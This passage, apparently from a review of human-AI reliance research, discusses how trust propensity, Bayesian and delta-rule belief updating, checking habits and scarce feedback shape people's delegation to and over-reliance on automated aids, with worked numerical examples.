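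If the same holds for behaviour, a trait should correlate most strongly with reliance in someone's first few encounters with an aid, and less strongly afterwards. An experiment that averages over a whole session would then understate how much the trait mattered at the start. But the same may not hold, because Patton's literature review concludes that trust and actual dependence on automation are too weakly related for one to stand in for the other.

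### An experiment with three tasks and one AI

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tracked beliefs and behaviour decision by decision. Their 240 participants, online workers in the US, did ten items in each of three tasks: judging whether a sentence was grammatical, planning a one-day trip, and answering questions about pictures. They had the same AI assistant throughout, with answers scripted to be right 30% of the time on grammar, 60% on travel and 90% on pictures. The researchers varied the order of the tasks.

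On each item, people chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer. They then saw the AI's answer and the correct one. After each of these 7,200 decisions, they rated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time and how confident they were in their own ability. Before the tasks, they filled in questionnaires on propensity to trust automation, AI literacy and need for cognition.

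Propensity to trust clearly affected people's first beliefs about the AI's accuracy, which were 8.4 points higher for each extra point on its five-point scale. The standard error (1.4) implies that propensity explains roughly 12% of the variance in people's average starting belief, a large effect for a trait in this field. Starting beliefs were also about 2 points higher for each extra point on the AI literacy scale. People higher in need for cognition started about 2 points lower, but this difference just missed significance.

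Only the opening ratings from each person's first task reflect beliefs held before any feedback, although Biswas and colleagues describe all the opening ratings this way. The analysis pools all three tasks, and by the second and third, people had already seen the AI succeed and fail at something else. If experience weakens the trait's effect, 8.4 underestimates it for complete newcomers.

The researchers then compared how people revised their beliefs with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for how evidence should change a belief. In this setting, the rule treats a starting belief as if it came from some number of past observations. Biswas and colleagues estimated that number by asking people what they would believe if the AI's next answer were right, and what they would believe if it were wrong. Someone whose answers hardly differ is treating the starting belief as worth many observations.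 After each outcome, the ideal change in belief is:

(outcome − current belief) / (observations the starting belief is worth + outcomes seen so far)

The outcome is coded 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. People updated in the right direction, but their steps averaged only 52% of the ideal Bayesian size. Answers to the "what if" questions were often inconsistent, and the strictest analysis could use only 3,430 updates. Other ways of handling the inconsistent answers gave 47% to 49%. Errors in the answers would add noise to the estimated ideal steps and make people look slower to update than they were, so "half the Bayesian rate" may be slightly too low.

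Both beliefs about the AI and self-confidence predicted whether people delegated. With both in the statistical model, a belief 10 points higher multiplied the odds of delegating by about 1.21, and self-confidence 10 points higher multiplied them by about 0.86. The two effects are nearly equal and opposite, as Lee and Moray's rule implies. Someone who rated the AI at 80 and themselves at 60 would have about twice the odds of delegating of someone with the ratings the other way round. (The paper's introduction says that self-confidence stopped mattering once the model included beliefs, but its results show the opposite.)

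Propensity to trust also predicted delegation among people with the same current belief, with each point multiplying the odds by about 1.34 (*p* < .05). This fits poorly with the learning account, under which the trait should affect behaviour through the belief. An 8.4-point rise in belief would multiply the odds by only about 1.16, so most of the trait's link with behaviour seems to be separate from what people said they believed. Some of this may be measurement error. If a slider rating captures a belief imperfectly, propensity will reflect part of the belief that the rating misses.

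None of these effects is large for a single decision. If ratings of the AI and of oneself each had a standard deviation of 25 points, beliefs about the AI would explain about 6% of the variance in whether someone delegated, and self-confidence about 4%. If propensity had a standard deviation of 0.7, it would explain about 1%. Learned beliefs explain more than the trait here, but most of the variation comes from something else, such as which task people were doing or inconsistency in their choices.

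The outcome also differs somewhat from automation bias, because people delegated without seeing the AI's answer and so had no wrong recommendation to examine and reject. On grammar, however, many of their decisions were clear over-reliance, because an AI that answers yes-or-no questions correctly 30% of the time does worse than random guessing.

### Carry-over from one task to the next

People whose belief about the AI was 10 points higher at the end of one task started the next task about 3 points higher. Biswas and colleagues interpret this as carry-over: experience with the AI on grammar, for example, shaped what people expected of it on travel. Their rational benchmark was a complete reset between tasks, because the AI's accuracy at one task was a poor guide to its accuracy at another.

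Another explanation is that someone who is generally optimistic about AI will give high ratings after one task and before the next, even if nothing carries over. An analysis in the paper's appendix removes such lasting differences by comparing each person only with themselves. The link then falls from 3 points to 0.4 and is no longer significant (*p* = .41). Much of what looks like learning across tasks is therefore probably a difference between people that is stable at least over the session.

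That analysis probably errs in the other direction, because each person moved between tasks only twice, and comparisons within so few observations tend to underestimate how much one belief affects the next. A cleaner test uses the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task, which depended on the randomised order and not on the person. People who had just seen the AI get 90% right started the next task about 5 points higher than people who had just seen it get 30% right. Carry-over is therefore real, but small for a 60-point difference in accuracy.

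Biswas and colleagues also cite experiments in which bad results from one algorithm made people less willing to use unrelated ones. An operator's reliance on a new aid may therefore depend partly on their experience with the last one. A questionnaire given on the operator's first day with the new aid would pick up some of that history, and researchers could easily mistake it for a trait.

### How fast two people converge

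A worked example shows how much of a trait's effect could survive experience. Suppose two people start using the same aid. One believes that it is right 90% of the time, and the other believes 60%. Each belief is worth ten observations, so it is as if one person had already seen the aid succeed nine times in ten and the other six times in ten. Both then see it succeed 21 times in 30. A Bayesian simply adds the imagined observations to the real ones:

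(9 + 21) / (10 + 30) = 75%

(6 + 21) / (10 + 30) = 67.5%

The gap between them shrinks from 30 points to 7.5. In general, the remaining share of the gap is *n* / (*n* + outcomes seen), where *n* is the number of observations the starting belief is worth. If each belief were worth 40 observations, 17 of the 30 points would remain.

People who update at half speed take half of each Bayesian step. Outcome number *t* then shrinks the gap by a factor of 1 − 0.5/(10 + *t*), and after 30 outcomes about half of it is left. The two people end up at roughly 80% and 65%, which is 15 points apart. (Biswas and colleagues compared people's steps with those of an ideal learner who had been updating at full speed all along. On that reading, the remaining gap would be nearer 19 points.)

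The next table converts these gaps into differences in how often people delegate. It uses the link between belief and delegation in the three-task experiment and assumes that the more sceptical person delegates half the time.

| | Gap in belief | Sceptical person delegates | Trusting person delegates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any experience | 30 points | 50% | 63% |
| After 30 outcomes, half speed | 15 points | 50% | 57% |
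| After 30 outcomes, full speed | 7.5 points | 50% | 53% |

The trait matters most at the beginning, and its effect fades without disappearing. But a 30-point gap in belief is extreme. At 8.4 points of belief per point of propensity, the two people would have to differ by 3.6 points on a scale that runs only from 1 to 5. For people one point apart, the effect through belief would be 50% against 54% at the start and 50% against 52% after 30 outcomes, so learning halves a difference that was already small.

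This limits how much the account can explain. It predicts that traits explain the most variation where people have no experience of the aid. The flood-barrier study, with its single decision and new assistant, is close to that situation, yet personality explained very little. The study did not measure propensity to trust, the trait most central to the account, so it isn't a decisive test.

Hass's skin-photograph experiment fits the learning account better in one respect. If the students' initial beliefs about the aid carried as much weight as ten observations, feedback on 100 photographs would cut a 30-point gap in those beliefs to about 3 points at full learning speed and 9 at half speed. It is therefore not surprising that personality had no detectable link with use of the aid. But the students' use of it varied widely, although they had all seen much the same record of its performance.

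Self-confidence might explain this. The aid was about as accurate as an untrained student, so many students would have had similar levels of trust and self-confidence, and a small difference in either could have determined whether they relied on the aid. But this would produce such a wide spread only if people switched fairly sharply when one overtook the other, and in the three-task experiment the change was gradual.

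### People who learn differently

The worked example assumes that everyone learns in the same way. Strickland, Farrell and colleagues (2024), in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, tested this by fitting several models of learning separately to data from each of 240 students who had classified ships with an automated aid. After each ship, the students saw whether the aid had been right and estimated the probability that it would be right next time. The aid's accuracy changed without warning in most versions of the task.

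Most of the models that fitted well were versions of the delta rule:

new belief = old belief + learning rate × (outcome − old belief)

Unlike Bayes' rule, this always gives recent outcomes more weight than old ones. The model that did best overall combined two such learners, a slow one with an average learning rate of .01 to .04 and a fast one with an average of .11 to .44. It used the slow estimate unless the two differed greatly, which would suggest that the aid had changed. One failure would lower an estimate of 80% to about 78% in a slow learner with a rate of .03, but to about 50% in a fast learner with a rate of .38.

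These rates determine how long a starting belief lasts. After 30 outcomes, a 30-point gap between two people shrinks to 22 points at a rate of .01 and to 9 points at a rate of .04. If people have characteristic learning rates, a trait measured before the task might keep predicting the behaviour of slow learners long after it stops predicting that of fast ones.

The students did seem to learn in different ways. One model fitted clearly better than the others for 83% of them, but that model varied between students. One of the delta rules fitted best for 26% to 61% of these students, depending on the version of the task. A model in which people never updated their starting belief fitted best for up to 47%. That figure came from a version in which students were told at the outset that the aid was 90% reliable, and its accuracy dropped only briefly, to 70%. The Bayesian model, which gives old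 and new outcomes equal weight, fitted best for at most 9%. So "half the Bayesian rate" is an average that may describe few individual students.

Starting beliefs varied as well. The standard errors for the two-learner model imply that students' estimated starting beliefs had a standard deviation of roughly 20 to 30 points, although some of that is fitting error. Even students who were told the aid was 90% reliable initially believed, on average, that it was about 80% reliable.

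Researchers in robotics have found similar differences in how trust changes. *Modeling and Predicting Trust Dynamics in Human-Robot Teaming* (2020) sorted people into three groups by how closely their trust followed a Bayesian model and how high it was on average. "Bayesian decision makers" adjusted their trust to the robot's performance and then settled, while the trust of "oscillators" kept swinging and that of "disbelievers" stayed low. Oscillators look like fast learners in Strickland and colleagues' sense, and disbelievers like people who started with low trust and did not update it.

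If these groups reflect lasting differences, questionnaires might predict which group a person belongs to. *Clustering Trust Dynamics in a Human-Robot Sequential Decision-Making Task* (2022) found the same three groups among 45 people. Disbelievers had lower expectations of automation than the others, and the groups also differed in extraversion and agreeableness. The paper reports the same test result for both traits (*F* = 4.991), so at least one is probably a copying error.

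*Predicting Trust Dynamics Type Using Seven Personal Characteristics* (2024) repeated the exercise with 130 people. High expectations of automation again distinguished the groups. Extraversion did too, but in 2022 disbelievers tended to be less extraverted than Bayesian decision makers, while in 2024 oscillators stood out as more extraverted. Agreeableness was not among the seven characteristics that differed. The most consistent result therefore concerns an expectation about automation, which is close to being a starting belief.

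Neither line of research shows that a way of learning is a trait. Strickland and colleagues' students judged 120 to 160 ships with one aid, and nobody checked whether the fast learners would also be fast with a different aid or a month later. Sorting people into groups does not establish that they are distinct types, because the method will divide any set of people into as many groups as the researcher requests. These studies measured beliefs and trust, so it is still unknown whether oscillators follow more wrong advice than other people.

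### Habits from the first few minutes

People may also learn a way of working with an aid, separately from forming a belief about its accuracy. Swaroop and colleagues found signs of this in their alien experiments, in an exploratory analysis of the people they had classed as less prone to over-rely.

In the first experiment, all participants spent ten minutes with a random mix of assistance before the kind of assistance changed. By then, they seemed to have learned to verify the AI's suggestions. In the second half of the session, they accepted only about 22% of wrong recommendations, whichever kind of assistance they had. In the second experiment, the change came after about six minutes. In the second half, participants who stayed on the random mix accepted 18% of wrong recommendations, while those who switched to personalised assistance, which mostly showed them the AI's recommendation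 first, accepted 41%.

The personalised assistance was the same in both experiments, so the rise from 22% to 41% suggests that the earlier experience made the difference. Swaroop and colleagues argue that six minutes was too short for people to get into the habit of verifying. Some of those who switched early did verify, while others accepted whatever the AI suggested or ignored it. The two experiments used different rules for deciding who was less prone to over-rely, but that can't explain the gap between 18% and 41%, because both figures come from the second experiment.

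A 23-point difference among people the researchers had put in the same category is larger than any plausible trait effect in these studies. However, it is an exploratory result from one task, and Swaroop and colleagues did not see the pattern among over-reliers. Those participants put less effort into the task, and the kind of assistance that worked best for them depended less on what they had seen before. Habits may be easier to shape in people who are already paying attention.

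If this is right, two people with identical traits could over-rely on the system at different rates because one of them trained on a version that made them answer before it did. The difference would look like a consistent personal one, but a personality questionnaire would not predict it.

### When experience teaches little

The experiments on belief updating gave people the correct answer after every decision, which few real settings do. If people learned the outcome of only three of 30 cases, a starting gap of 30 points would still be 23 points after full Bayesian updating. The effects of traits and first impressions should therefore last longest where feedback is scarce, as in much of medicine.

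Missing feedback can also create differences between people. Suppose two users both start out believing that an aid is right 80% of the time, with the belief worth ten observations, and the aid is in fact right 21 times in 30. One of them checks every recommendation and finds all nine errors. The other never checks, notices nothing wrong, and counts all 30 as successes. Their beliefs after Bayesian updating are:

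(8 + 21) / (10 + 30) = 72.5%

(8 + 30) / (10 + 30) = 95%

They began with the same belief and now differ by 22.5 points because their checking habits determined what each could learn. If the habit of checking is a trait, experience has amplified it here, whereas experience wore the trait away in the earlier example. Sceptics can fall into the opposite trap. Lee and See (2004) point out in *Trust in Automation* that people who distrust a system tend not to use it, and so see little that could change their minds.

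When failures are rare, operators have little to learn from, even with perfect feedback. If an aid fails once in 500 uses, about two-thirds of people who have used it 200 times will not have seen it fail. The other third will have seen at least one failure, and those who learn like the fast learners in the ship experiment may then trust the aid far less for a while. These operators would differ in how much they rely on the aid because of luck rather than any personal trait.

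People who correctly learn how accurate an aid is can still show automation bias, because accepting everything a very good aid recommends is often sensible. Its users may all learn to do this and so over-rely to much the same degree, whatever their traits.
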